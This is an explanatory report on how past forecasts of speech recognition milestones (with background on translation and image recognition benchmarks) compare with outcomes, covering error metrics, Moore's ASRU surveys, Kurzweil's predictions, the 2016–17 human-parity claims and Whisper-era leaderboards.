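# Past forecasts of speech, translation and image recognition milestones and how they fared

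## What counts as a forecast of an AI milestone, and how is it scored?

Three of the oldest goals of artificial intelligence are speech recognition, which turns speech into text; machine translation, which turns text in one language into text in another; and image recognition, which names what a picture shows. For decades computers did all three far worse than people, and between the early 1990s and 2016 researchers and public figures predicted when they would catch up. Many of the predicted dates have passed, so those predictions can be checked.

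A usable forecast names a milestone, meaning a task and a level of performance on it, and gives either a date or a probability of reaching the milestone by some date. "Computers will understand speech some day" has no date, so no outcome could prove it wrong. Someone must then decide whether and when the milestone was reached, which forecasters call resolution. That decision depends heavily on how they measure performance.

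### Measuring the three tasks

The standard measure for speech is the word error rate: the number of wrong, missing and inserted words divided by the number of words actually spoken. Romero-Fresco and Fresno, in *The accuracy of automatic and human live captions in English*, give a real case from British television. Someone said "there is the fence now" and the automatic caption read "Darius defense now". Two words are wrong ("Darius" for "there", "defense" for "fence"), two are missing, and the speaker said five:

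(2 wrong + 2 missing + 0 inserted) / 5 spoken = 80%

In another of their examples, "for the first time since 1984" became "for the first time since 1980 for". One word was wrong and one was inserted, so the word error rate is two errors divided by six spoken words, or 33%. The rate can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors.

Word error rate counts a dropped "the" the same as a wrong year. Studies of captions therefore often use the NER model instead, in which trained evaluators grade each error as minor, standard or serious by how much it harms the viewer's understanding. The pass mark is 98%, and Canada's broadcasting regulator has required it of live captions since 2019. A 98% NER score is not equivalent to a 2% word error rate.

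For images, the best-known test is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its annual contest, which began in 2010, used 1,000 categories and ranked systems by top-5 error, the share of images for which the correct label is not among the system's five best guesses. If a photograph is labelled "tabby cat", for example, a system succeeds even if "tabby cat" is only its fourth guess. The contest allowed five guesses because a photograph often shows several objects but has only one label. Top-5 error does not measure how often the first guess is right, which is probably what most people have in mind when they hear that a computer "recognises" pictures.

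Translation is harder to score, because a sentence has many good translations. The usual automatic method counts the words and short runs of words that the system's output shares with a reference translation that a person made in advance. BLEU, which IBM researchers introduced in 2002, counts shared runs of one to four words over a whole test set and penalizes output that is too short. It is easy to compute but can mislead. If the reference is "the committee rejected the plan", the output "the committee turned down the plan" has the right meaning and matches on four of its six words, while "the committee approved the plan" has the opposite meaning and matches on four of its five.

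The alternative is to have judges rate a translation for accuracy and fluency, or to test how well readers understand it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), an advisory committee's report to three US government agencies, describes a test in which readers answered questions on Russian documents, some in human translation and some in raw machine output. In physics, those with the machine output were 10% less accurate and 21% slower, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Such tests come closer to measuring what users care about, but they are slow and expensive, and the result depends on who the readers are.

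Every score is an average over one set of test material. When researchers announce human parity, they mean a score equal to that of a stated group of people on a stated test. A system can reach parity and still be brittle, meaning it fails on inputs that differ only modestly from those it handles well. Price noted in *Speech Trends and Predictions, or Do We Need Text?* (1998) that speech recognisers did reasonably well with careful speakers in quiet rooms but could degrade severely with even minor noise. One translation system whose output ALPAC printed got the dogs and mice right in a list of laboratory animals, but left the Russian word for rats untranslated and turned the guinea pigs into "the maritime piglets". Image classifiers of the 2010s that recognised cows in a field often missed a cow on a beach, because nearly all the cows in their training photographs stood on grass.

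### Test scores, feasibility and adoption

A forecast can concern a test score, feasibility (whether a system can do the task at all), or adoption (whether people commonly use a system for the task). Forecasters and their readers often fail to distinguish these.

In November 2009 Google launched automatic captions on YouTube for a handful of partner channels, mostly universities. Harrenstien (2009), announcing them for Google, conceded that they were not perfect, but the launch showed that videos could be captioned automatically. Google soon turned them on for everyone. A year after the launch, people had watched videos with automatic captions more than 23 million times, according to Harrenstien (2010), in *Happy Birthday Automatic Captions! Celebrate with more videos and higher quality*.

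Automatic captions took much longer to reach the 98% pass mark. Romero-Fresco and Fresno measured them on television programmes and found an average of 95.7% in 2018 and 96.3% in both 2020 and 2021. Two Canadian broadcasters passed consistently in 2020–21, with 52 of 55 samples at 98% or better, but their staff had loaded local names and other vocabulary into the software. The same researchers found unaided scores of 99.1% to 99.9% only with a newer generation of recognisers, including OpenAI's Whisper, and those were first tests on well-recorded speeches and interviews. So "automatic captions work" came true in 2009 if the criterion is that viewers used them, around 2021 if it is passing with staff help, and a little later if it is passing unaided. Viewers used the captions for a decade before they met the broadcasters' standard, presumably because captions full of mistakes are still better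 than none.

Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, report that speech researchers surveyed in 1997 gave 2010 as their median date for the statement "TV closed captioning is automatic and pervasive". The forecast looks very accurate if it is read as being about feasibility, but "pervasive" refers to adoption. On that reading it missed by a wide margin, since respondents to the same question in 2021 still put the event in the future, at 2025.

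Later surveys tried to close this gap with instructions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) told machine learning researchers to call a task feasible once a leading, well-funded lab could build a system for it in under a year, whether or not any lab would want to. This removes the question of adoption, but outsiders cannot always tell what a lab could have done in a year if it had tried.

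### Scoring a forecast

The simplest score is the number of years between the forecast date and the event. Surveys usually report the median, or middle, forecast, which is usually the year by which respondents think the event is as likely as not to have happened. If the median is 2020 and the event happens in 2016, the group underestimated progress by four years. If it happens in 2025, the group was five years too optimistic. One miss is weak evidence of bias, because an event with even odds of happening by 2020 should happen later half the time. Only repeated misses in the same direction suggest bias, and even these are weaker evidence if a single technical advance brought several of the milestones forward together.

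Scoring forecasts before all their dates have passed can also bias the results. In December 2026, a forecast with a median of 2035 can already have proved too late, if the event has happened, but it cannot prove too early until 2035 has passed. Anyone who counts only the settled cases among such forecasts will therefore find only underestimates of progress.

Where forecasters gave probabilities, one can use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Take someone who gave a 70% chance to an event that happened and a 40% chance to one that did not:

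(0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.4 − 0)² = 0.16

Brier score = (0.09 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.125

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

This calculation needs a probability for a particular date. A fixed-years question asks for one directly, such as the chance of an event within ten years. A fixed-probabilities question asks for the year when the chance reaches a given level, such as 50%. People give different answers to the two forms, although the answers should match. AI Impacts asked some respondents when there would be a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was in 40 years. It asked others how likely this was within 40 years, and the median answer was 30%. A forecaster's apparent pessimism may therefore come partly from the form of the question.

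A scoring formula doesn't help much when the milestone is loosely worded. It is unclear whether the Canadian captions were "automatic", given that employees maintained the glossaries, or whether captioning half of all channels would make captions "pervasive", and in which countries. The phrase "as well as a human" is also ambiguous. In the 2018 part of their study, Romero-Fresco and Fresno compared two recognition engines with respeakers, people who repeat a programme's dialogue clearly into speech recognition software. The respeakers averaged 97% accuracy and the engines 95.7%. Excluding the engines' punctuation errors raises their average to 97.3%, just above the respeakers'. Yet stenographers, who type on special keyboards, averaged 99.1% on a different set of clips in 2020, well above the 2018 engines. A referee could reasonably have declared parity in 2018 or refused to, depending on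 whether punctuation counted and which humans set the standard.

### Why the forecasters of the 1990s were wary

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, a computer translated Russian sentences into English before an audience of reporters. The system had a vocabulary of 250 items and six rules (Hutchins 2004, *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*). Its makers had picked the sixty-odd sentences in advance. Most were about organic chemistry, and none was a question or a negative. Léon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown University, reportedly forecast that machine translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might be a fact in "five, perhaps three, years". IBM did caution, as quoted in the trade magazine CIO, that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. In 1966, after both of Dostert's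 dates had passed, ALPAC found that no machine had yet produced useful translations of general scientific text without human editing, and saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of this. The committee also remarked that the samples from 1954 were more readable than the output of 1964. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, calls this comparison a major flaw, because the demonstration handled only sentences that its makers had built it for, while the later systems faced unprepared text. His objection is fair to the later systems, but the use of prepared sentences is also why the demonstration had misled people.

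The report did lasting damage to the field's standing. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, thought the bloom was "now off the rose". According to Hutchins, substantial US funding stopped for some twenty years and an interest in machine translation became "almost shameful", although a few projects carried on and the government had stopped funding Georgetown's before the committee reported. In 1969 the committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, turned to speech in a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He argued that people follow speech largely because they know what a conversation is about, so a machine able to type whatever it heard would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language. He gave no date, so nobody can score the argument as early or late. He also likened most workers in the field to "mad inventors" and "untrustworthy engineers".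 Wilpon (1994), in *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications*, judged that Pierce's argument had curtailed research without stopping it. Wilpon thought Pierce was still right that no machine could transcribe natural speech like a trained stenographer, but wrong to have overlooked how useful a recogniser with a very small vocabulary could be on the telephone.

By the 1990s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation had good reason to prefer measuring progress to making promises. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of a founder of statistical speech recognition, Liberman (2010) credits Jelinek with helping to make competitive evaluation of algorithms the normal way to do research. Hutchins noticed that machine translation researchers had become less willing to speculate for journalists. Speech researchers still made forecasts, at least among themselves. But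 Moore and Marxer report that when the answers to their 1997 survey were gloomy, the researchers considered how funding agencies might react and agreed not to publish them.

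## What did speech researchers expect between 1993 and 2015?

In 1993 the US National Academy of Sciences held a colloquium on voice communication between people and machines, and the papers came out as a book in 1994. One session looked ahead to 2001, the year in which HAL, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, converses with astronauts. *Speech Technology in the Year 2001* (Levinson and Fallside, 1994) reports that the organisers first wanted "blue sky" ideas, but the speakers preferred to discuss what was likely to grow out of existing work.

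### Forecasts for the year 2001

Speech recognition already worked for narrow purposes. Wilpon's *Applications of Voice-Processing Technology in Telecommunications* describes an AT&T system that detected key words such as "collect" in calls to the operator, and estimates that it would be handling over a billion calls a year by the end of 1993. But AT&T's relay service for deaf callers still needed an operator to type what the hearing person said, because no machine could recognize fluent speech regardless of speaker and topic. Machines also handled noise worse than people did. Flanagan (1994), in *Speech Communication*, reports that people typically matched a machine's accuracy with 10 to 15 decibels more noise relative to the speech, or about 10 to 30 times the noise power.

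Flanagan had dug out slides of five-year and ten-year projections he made in 1980, and about half had proved accurate. Among other things, he had missed a method of compressing speech that later became important, although he had been in close contact with the research behind it. He now expected that in 2000 people would converse with machines using vocabularies of 100,000 words, provided that the conversation stuck to a particular task. Recognising any speaker on any subject would "still be on the far horizon". Yet he also wrote that if researchers found algorithms to exploit the computing power he foresaw, there might be "a HAL-like conversational machine" in 2001. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the second was a flourish. *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines*, a Bell Labs abstract from 1990, had been firmer in predicting that no computer would be able to converse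 with everyone on all topics by 2001.

Furui's *Toward the Ultimate Synthesis/Recognition System* (1994) gave the most specific schedule, adapted from a textbook. Commercial systems would have vocabularies of 100 to 1,000 words in 1995 and 5,000 to 20,000 words in 2000, by which time there would be dictation machines. The last row, for unrestricted vocabulary and spontaneous speech, was dated "2000+", which is too open-ended to be shown too early or too late.

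In his keynote, *The Future of Voice-Processing Technology in the World of Computers and Communications*, Kato (1994) based his forecast on expected progress in computer chips. He started from a system that the Japanese company NEC had demonstrated in 1991, which recognised 1,000 words in continuous speech, and assumed that ten times the vocabulary would need ten times the hardware. He expected chips of the 2000s to have about a hundred times as many logic gates and run about ten times as fast, so a recogniser for 10,000 words would fit on a handful of them. Kato had worked on speech for 35 years and thought the field was "only halfway" to a smart interface, with the harder half still to come.

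At the colloquium, Atal listed unsolved problems that pointed to gaps in the science, including learning, adapting to new conditions and handling meaning, but he gave no dates. A year later, in *Speech Recognition by Machines*, Atal (1995) judged that recognising fluent speech with a large vocabulary was not feasible unless the system could rely on constraints on grammar and meaning. Tasks such as recognising voice commands, names and strings of digits were within reach of existing technology. Systems for other tasks worked well in the laboratory but needed more research before they would be useful outside it.

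Wilpon, for whom matching a trained stenographer was an ultimate goal "still not within sight in 1994", nevertheless made six predictions, including these:

- Before 2000, engineers would build large-vocabulary recognition into specific, highly structured services.
- By 2000, more people would get information remotely by talking to a machine than by pressing telephone keys.
- Synthetic speech of truly human quality would take at least another decade.
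- Machines would understand speech far less well than people until "well into the next century", and services that depended on understanding unrestricted speech would not reach the mass market for several decades.

He added a seventh, that at least one of the six would be wrong.

Wilpon's forecast about telephone keys was probably wrong. In 2003, Moore, whose surveys are described below, asked speech researchers when most automated telephone systems would accept speech beyond digits, and their median answer was 2008. Wilpon's forecast about unrestricted speech was much more accurate. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice in 2023, about three decades after he wrote. He had remarked that technology forecasts tend to be too optimistic about the short term and too pessimistic about the long term, but only his own short-term forecast fits that pattern.

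Dictation machines arrived earlier than Furui had forecast. In April 1997 Dragon Systems released NaturallySpeaking, the first commercial program to take dictation in continuous speech, and IBM followed in June. In *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*, Moore (2005) calls Dragon's release a surprise.

Levinson made the most pessimistic forecast in the book. He believed researchers would eventually build a machine indistinguishable from a person in spoken communication, but that those at the colloquium would most likely never see it. He hoped their successors would not wonder "why we were so conservative in our thinking". Current voice systems are close enough to that goal that his worry looks reasonable.

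### How the ASRU surveys worked

The 1994 book gives the opinions of a few prominent people. The best evidence of what the wider field expected comes from surveys at the IEEE workshop on Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU). Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, ran the first in 1997 and has repeated it every six years.

In 1997 Moore gave workshop attendees a sheet with twelve statements, including one about automatic TV captions, and asked them to "insert the year in which you estimate the statement will become true", or an X for "never". Of the 180 attendees, 81 returned the sheet. In 2003, 105 out of 222 did. Moore kept the original statements each time and added new ones in 2003, 2009 and 2015, for a total of thirty. From 2009 people answered online.

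Asking people to date the same statements each time makes it possible to track how opinion changes, but the instruction does not mention probability. One person might give the year by which the event is as likely as not, and another the year by which it is nearly certain. Someone who sees a 40% chance that it will never happen cannot say so. Without probabilities, Brier scores can't be calculated, so only the dates can be checked.

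The mood at the 1997 workshop was good because the dictation programs had just come out and the United States and the European Union were both funding large projects, so the negative answers were a surprise. The researchers withheld some results with funders in mind, and Moore didn't publish them until 2005, together with those from 2003. Until then, the field's published forecasts understated its pessimism.

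Moore and Marxer give these overall results for the original twelve statements. The row that leaves out two statements is a simple average of their figures for the other ten.

| | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 81 | 105 | 127 | 61 | 21 |
| Overall median | 2010 | 2020 | 2028 | 2025 | 2030 |
| Years after the survey | 13 | 17 | 19 | 10 | 9 |
| "Never" | 17% | 22% | 28% | 17% | 2% |
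| "Never", leaving out two statements | 8% | 13% | 17% | 8% | under 1% |

The two omitted statements were close to jokes. One was "No more need for speech research". The other was that hoarseness from talking to computers would become a leading cause of absence from work, so people would buy keyboards instead. Until 2015 most respondents answered "never" to both, which roughly doubled the overall share of "never" answers. With or without these statements, scepticism rose until 2009 and then fell.

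Some of the answers were jokes too. One person in 1997 wrote that speech research had become unnecessary in 1984. Another answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

Such answers can badly distort an average. Moore's 2005 paper reports means, and the mean date for automatic captions moved from 2031 in the first survey, in 1997, to 2018 in the second, while the median moved from 2010 to 2012. The latest date anyone gave in 1997 was 3001. About 75 people gave a date, so if only one of them wrote 3001, removing that answer lowers the 1997 mean to about 2018, and the apparent change disappears. One such answer hardly affects a median, so medians are the better guide here.

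### A future that kept its distance

The most common answers were roughly 10 years away in both of the first two surveys, as the respondent who wrote "in 10 years" had suggested. They fell between 2005 and 2010 in the 1997 survey, and between 2010 and 2015 in the 2003 survey. Moore saw this as a habit of placing most hard problems a fixed distance into the future. The overall median rose from 13 years away in 1997 to 19 years away in 2009.

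Respondents also favoured round numbers. One statement was that a person could talk on the telephone with an automatic system for more than ten minutes without realising it wasn't human. The median answer was 2050 in 1997, 2003 and 2009. Respondents probably used 2050 to mean "a very long time", since they are unlikely to have weighed the evidence three times and arrived at the same year.

In 2009 there was no correlation between how long people had worked in the field and how optimistic they were.

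In 2015, the median distance fell to ten years. Moore and Marxer, who reported on the first four surveys, suggest that this was because Apple had launched its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and because deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, had begun to improve recognition. Respondents in 2021 seemed even more confident, with hardly any answering "never", but only 21 people took part. Of these, 62% gave their names, compared with 4% in 2003. People willing to give their names may well differ from those who are not, so some of the change from 2015 could be due to who answered.

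### Human-level accuracy, captions and public records

The statements most relevant to transcription were these. Each cell shows the median year and, in brackets, the share who answered "never".

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition accuracy equals that of the average human transcriber | 2020 (9%) | 2030 (19%) | 2035 (19%) | 2030 (4%) | 2030 (0%) |
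| TV captioning is automatic and pervasive | 2010 (8%) | 2012 (8%) | 2020 (13%) | 2023 (5%) | 2025 (0%) |
| Public proceedings, such as courts and parliaments, are transcribed automatically | 2020 (6%) | 2020 (4%) | 2030 (16%) | 2030 (0%) | 2030 (0%) |
| Most recognisers have completely abandoned hidden Markov models | not asked | 2040 (41%) | 2033 (29%) | 2025 (9%) | 2025 (0%) |

Moore and Marxer print "+3" beside the 1997 median for captions. This should be +13, since 2010 is thirteen years after 1997.

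The forecast date for human-level accuracy receded between 1997 and 2009. The median respondent put it 23 years away in 1997 and 26 years away in 2009. Respondents in 2015 put it 15 years away. In 2016, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity on recorded telephone conversations. If that counts, the 1997 forecast was 4 years too late, the 2009 forecast 19 years and the 2015 forecast 14 years, so both later forecasts were less accurate than the 1997 one.

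Microsoft's announcement may not count, however. The 2021 respondents knew or could have known about it and still gave 2030. They presumably took "the average human transcriber" to mean someone who can handle noise, accents and several people talking at once, not just one set of telephone recordings. Some of the 2015 respondents had already remarked that companies were claiming human-level performance on particular tasks, but they apparently did not think this settled the question.

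Researchers had good reasons for pessimism in the middle of this period. Price judged in 1998 that machines remained significantly worse than people despite ten years of remarkable progress. In the early 2000s the word error rate on telephone conversations was still 25–30%, according to Speech Technology Magazine's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, and it was much higher for meetings recorded by microphones a few feet away. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just started a programme called EARS that aimed to cut the error rate on conversational speech to a fifth of its level within five years. That would have meant about 5–6%, which recognisers did not reach on such calls until about 2016. The researchers surveyed in 2003 evidently didn't expect such a result to bring human-level accuracy soon. Their median forecast put human-level accuracy 27 years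 away, which proved too pessimistic.

In every survey, respondents expected automatic captions 5 to 18 years before human-level accuracy. They must have thought that broadcasters would accept captions worse than a person's, and viewers did accept them. They were more cautious about courts and parliaments, which Moore and Marxer attribute to the reliability that official transcripts need. In 2003, the median date for public proceedings stayed at 2020 while the date for human-level accuracy slipped to 2030, but from 2015 the two dates were the same.

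The predicted dates for other statements moved later because people found something better than speech. In 1997, the median prediction for when most airline reservations would be made by voice was 2007. By 2015, the median had moved to 2032, and 41% of respondents answered "never". Respondents explained that booking on the web was easier. The forecast would have failed even if voice systems had been able to take bookings for years.

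Another statement was that more than half of new PCs would have dictation on them, either at purchase or shortly after. In 1997 no one answered "never", and the median answer was 2000. In the discussion that year, many people were sure that most PCs would come with dictation, but there was much speculation about how many owners would use it. The median moved back to 2010 in the 2003 survey and to 2015 in the 2009 survey. But most new PCs probably had dictation by then, because Microsoft had included it in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in 2007. Respondents seem to have been predicting when people would use dictation, even though the statement only required new PCs to have it.

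### Kurzweil's faster timetable

Six of the eight statements added to Moore's survey in 2003 came from optimistic predictions by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had developed speech recognition products. The predictions appeared in his books *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) and *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). The table leaves out the statement about translation.

| Kurzweil's prediction | Kurzweil's date | 2003 median | 2009 median | 2015 median | 2021 median |
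|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most text is created by continuous speech recognition | 2009 | 2100 | never | 2050 | 2050 |
| An intelligent answering machine finds out what callers want and how urgent it is | 2000s | 2015 | 2020 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Most routine business is between a person and a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2060 | 2040 | 2070 |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and two-way speech | 2019 | 2053 | 2100 | 2045 | 2050 |
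| Pocket-sized listening machines are commonly available for people with impaired hearing | 2019 | 2020 | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |

The researchers were right about dictation. Kurzweil had forecast that most text would be dictated by 2009. In that year's survey, the earliest date any respondent gave was 2010, and 56% thought most text never would be dictated. Better speech recognition alone would not have made the forecast come true. One respondent in 2015 pointed out that many people have little practice putting their thoughts into clear spoken sentences, and others noted that alternative ways of using a computer may work better or offer more privacy.

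Kurzweil did better where a prediction depended less on people's habits. In 2019 Google released Live Transcribe, a free Android app that shows deaf and hard-of-hearing people what others are saying. The app is a fair match for his pocket-sized listening machine and came out in the year he gave, one year before the median forecast researchers gave in 2003. In 2018 Google added a feature to its Pixel phones that answers a call and asks who is calling and why, about a decade later than Kurzweil had predicted and three years later than the researchers' median. Respondents in 2021 still expected both predictions to come true in the future, perhaps because they did not consider the products common or good enough.

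Kurzweil's record on speech technology is therefore mixed. His forecasts of what devices could do were on time or about ten years early, but his forecasts of what most people would do were far too early. The researchers' caution served them well in forecasting people's behavior, but less well in forecasting human-level accuracy, which hardly depends on people's habits.

### The method they expected to keep

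The last row in the table of transcription statements concerns how recognisers work. A hidden Markov model represents speech as a sequence of unseen states, roughly the successive parts of each sound. It assigns a probability to each move from one state to the next and to each acoustic measurement a state might produce. Training estimates these probabilities from recordings, and the recogniser searches for the sequence of states, and hence of words, that best explains the sound.

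Atal described the introduction of hidden Markov models in the early 1980s as "a giant step", and by 1995 most successful systems used them. Recognisers combined them with n-gram language models, which estimate how likely a word is from the one or two words before it. In 2003, Moore asked when most systems would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. 41% of respondents answered "never", and the median was 2040. For n-grams, 47% answered "never", and the median was 2100.

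That median of 2040 was ten years later than the 2003 median for human-level accuracy. Group medians don't show what any one person believed, but these two suggest that many researchers expected to match human transcribers by refining their existing method. Refinement was slow, so on that assumption it made sense to expect slow progress.

Some of their colleagues disagreed. At the 1993 colloquium, Atal and Furui had called for fundamental research because they thought the existing science of speech could not support the systems people wanted. The Kurzweil Library's *Communicating with machines* later quoted a researcher who thought the next generation of speech technology would need algorithms beyond hidden Markov models. These critics were right that the field needed a different method. In 1995 Atal even listed artificial neural networks, which eventually replaced the existing method, as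 one of three approaches to recognition. But the best results at the time came from statistical pattern recognition supplemented by knowledge of phonetics, and he gave no sign that he expected neural networks to overtake it.

Opinion changed quickly once neural networks began to outperform other methods. By 2015, the share of respondents who thought hidden Markov models would never disappear had dropped to 9%, and the median forecast for their disappearance had moved earlier, to 2025. In the same survey, the median forecast for when deep neural networks would replace all the major components of a speech system was 2022. Respondents expected matching a human transcriber's accuracy to take eight years longer, with a median of 2030.

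## When did machines transcribe speech as well as people, and where do they still fail?

Machines matched professional transcribers on a standard test of telephone conversations in 2016. By 2024 they could transcribe accented English in noise about as well as a typical listener. They still cannot handle every recording that a careful transcriber can. Any of these three standards is a fair reading of "as well as a person", so people who agree on the evidence can still disagree about whether machines have reached the milestone.

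### An order of magnitude behind

The first dictation programs for continuous speech went on sale in 1997. That year, *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) measured how far machines still lagged behind people by comparing the lowest published error rates for each on the same or similar recordings.

| Material | Best machine | People |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of spoken digits (share of strings with any mistake) | 0.72% | 0.009% |
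| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Read queries to a naval database | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Read newspaper sentences with loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Read business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Telephone conversations (Switchboard) | 43% | 4% |

The machine figures come from different recognisers, each the best on its material and usually tuned carefully by its makers. Some of the human figures are flattering too, since the 0.8% is the majority vote of three listeners and the 0.1% comes from one person. Even so, machines usually made at least ten times as many errors as people, and the gap tended to widen in difficult conditions.

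Switchboard, in the last row, matters most for what followed. It is a collection of telephone calls in which strangers chat about a set topic, such as credit cards. Lippmann describes an experiment in which people held similar conversations and then read the transcripts aloud. The machine got 52.6% of the words wrong in the original conversations and 28.8% in the read versions. The words were the same, so casual speech caused nearly half of the errors in the original conversations.

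Lippmann also had evidence against Pierce's argument that people rely mostly on context to follow speech. Listeners who heard nonsense such as "The cuff golf told the hold dive" got 2% of the inserted words wrong, while a recogniser with a similar vocabulary and no grammar got 17% wrong. People evidently hear speech sounds very well even when the words carry little meaning. Lippmann concluded that research on modelling those sounds could narrow the gap.

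### The plateau, and how neural networks ended it

By 2004 researchers in DARPA's EARS programme had cut the error rate on telephone conversations to roughly 15%, but it barely changed for the rest of the decade. In 2011 Microsoft researchers reported that a deep neural network made about a third fewer errors on such calls than the older method under the same conditions, and other laboratories soon followed.

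Error rates then fell quickly. In *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015) reported a word error rate of 8.0% on the Switchboard test, with 23% fewer errors than in IBM's previous best published result. IBM reached 6.6% the next year. The rate had been 14% "just a few years ago", according to *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017).

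These systems still used hidden Markov models. Neural networks estimated how well each slice of sound fitted each state of the model, and other networks estimated which sequences of words were plausible. The researchers who in 2003 expected to reach human-level accuracy with hidden Markov models were therefore right in a narrow sense, though the improvement came from neural networks, which few of them had been counting on.

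### Why Microsoft and IBM measured different people

In October 2016 Microsoft announced human parity. The test, which the US standards agency NIST had assembled in 2000, has two parts. One consists of Switchboard calls between strangers. The other, CallHome, consists of calls between friends and relatives, who speak more casually. IBM tested its own system and its own transcribers on the same recordings a few months later. These are the word error rates, with Microsoft's taken from the revised version of its paper:

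| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3–6.1% | 6.9–8.7% |

The two systems performed about equally well, so the disagreement about parity was over how well people transcribe. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) wanted to measure how well professionals do in their ordinary work. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial vendor every week, and one week the researchers included the test recordings without comment. One person transcribed them and another corrected the result. The transcribers worked from the same short clips as the machine, each containing only one side of the call.

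IBM wanted to know how well people can transcribe speech. Its vendor, Appen, chose native speakers with a good record. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) points out that these transcribers knew they were part of an experiment. They studied the transcription guidelines beforehand and listened to each recording three or four times, spending 12 to 14 hours on each hour of audio. A senior colleague then checked their work, and IBM used the best of the three results as its human baseline.

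All this care made little difference on Switchboard but a large one on CallHome. On Switchboard, IBM's system beat one of the three transcribers even after the transcripts were checked, and lost to the other two by less than half a percentage point. On CallHome, even IBM's weakest transcriber, before any checking, did clearly better than either machine. Saon and colleagues traced the gap between the two human scores on CallHome mainly to words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out.

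They also gave a reason to discount the machines' results on Switchboard. Of the 40 speakers in that part of the test, 36 also appear in the training recordings, so a system could have learned their voices. Nearly all of the training calls were also between strangers. CallHome was less familiar and is probably the better guide to how a 2017 recogniser would have done on a new recording.

Lippmann's 4% figure does not settle which baseline is right. It came from transcripts that linguists and speech scientists had checked by listening repeatedly and voting on difficult passages. Xiong and colleagues could trace the figure only to a "personal communication".

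Machines matched people on a standard test in 2016 by Microsoft's baseline, which was the ordinary output of paid professionals and so what most customers would have received. Measured against IBM's best transcriber, they reached parity on Switchboard in August 2017, when Microsoft reported a word error rate of 5.1%. By IBM's baseline, they had not reached parity on CallHome by either date. The median forecast in Moore's 2015 survey was 2030, though for a vaguer and probably harder standard.

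### What Whisper changed

IBM trained its 2017 system on just under 2,000 hours of telephone calls that others had recorded and transcribed for research. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio and whatever transcripts came with it. Researchers call this method weak supervision because many of the transcripts contained mistakes. Whisper uses a single neural network instead of hidden Markov models. The network takes in sound and produces text piece by piece, much as a language model does.

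Earlier recognisers tended to do well on the kind of recording they had trained on and badly on others. OpenAI built Whisper to work on unfamiliar recordings without further training. It reported that Whisper matched an earlier system on the most popular test, which uses audiobooks, and made about half as many errors as that system across a range of unfamiliar tests. *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) judges Whisper often competitive with systems trained specifically for each test.

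Speech recognisers that perform almost equally well on clean recordings can differ widely when there is background noise. In a University of Hamburg experiment reported in *Too Good to Be True*, De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) tested several recognisers with and without noise. On clean speech, a version of wav2vec 2.0, which Meta released in 2020, got 96.1% of words right and a large version of Whisper got 98.1%. With noise added, Whisper fell only to 94.1%, while wav2vec 2.0 fell to 70.2%.

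Whisper also brought a new kind of failure. Because it has learned what text usually looks like, it sometimes writes fluent sentences that nobody said. It can also repeat a phrase over and over. In the worst case de Oliveira and colleagues found, it made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. They capped the penalty for such cases so that a few of them would not distort the averages.

### Error rates in 2026

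The Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of speech recognition systems hosted by the AI company Hugging Face, averages each system's error rate over recordings such as audiobooks, talks, meetings and companies' earnings calls. It covered 86 systems on 27 March 2026, according to an updated version of *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The lowest average error rate was 5.42% on English clips of up to 30 seconds and 7.32% on longer recordings. The latest large version of Whisper scored 7.44% and 11.2%.

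The other is Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*. In late November 2026 its best score was 1.7%, for a system from Alibaba, and several others were at about 2%. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 scored 5.83% on the first leaderboard's short clips and 2.2% on the second leaderboard, so the lower scores there don't mean that errors fell by two thirds between March and November. Artificial Analysis corrected mistakes in the reference transcripts of two of its three test sets, and the third, which counts for half the score, is its own. Much of the measured error on the older tests may therefore come from mistakes in the reference transcripts.

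Transcription systems have improved since Whisper. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, the best ones make less than half as many errors as Whisper does on the same tests.

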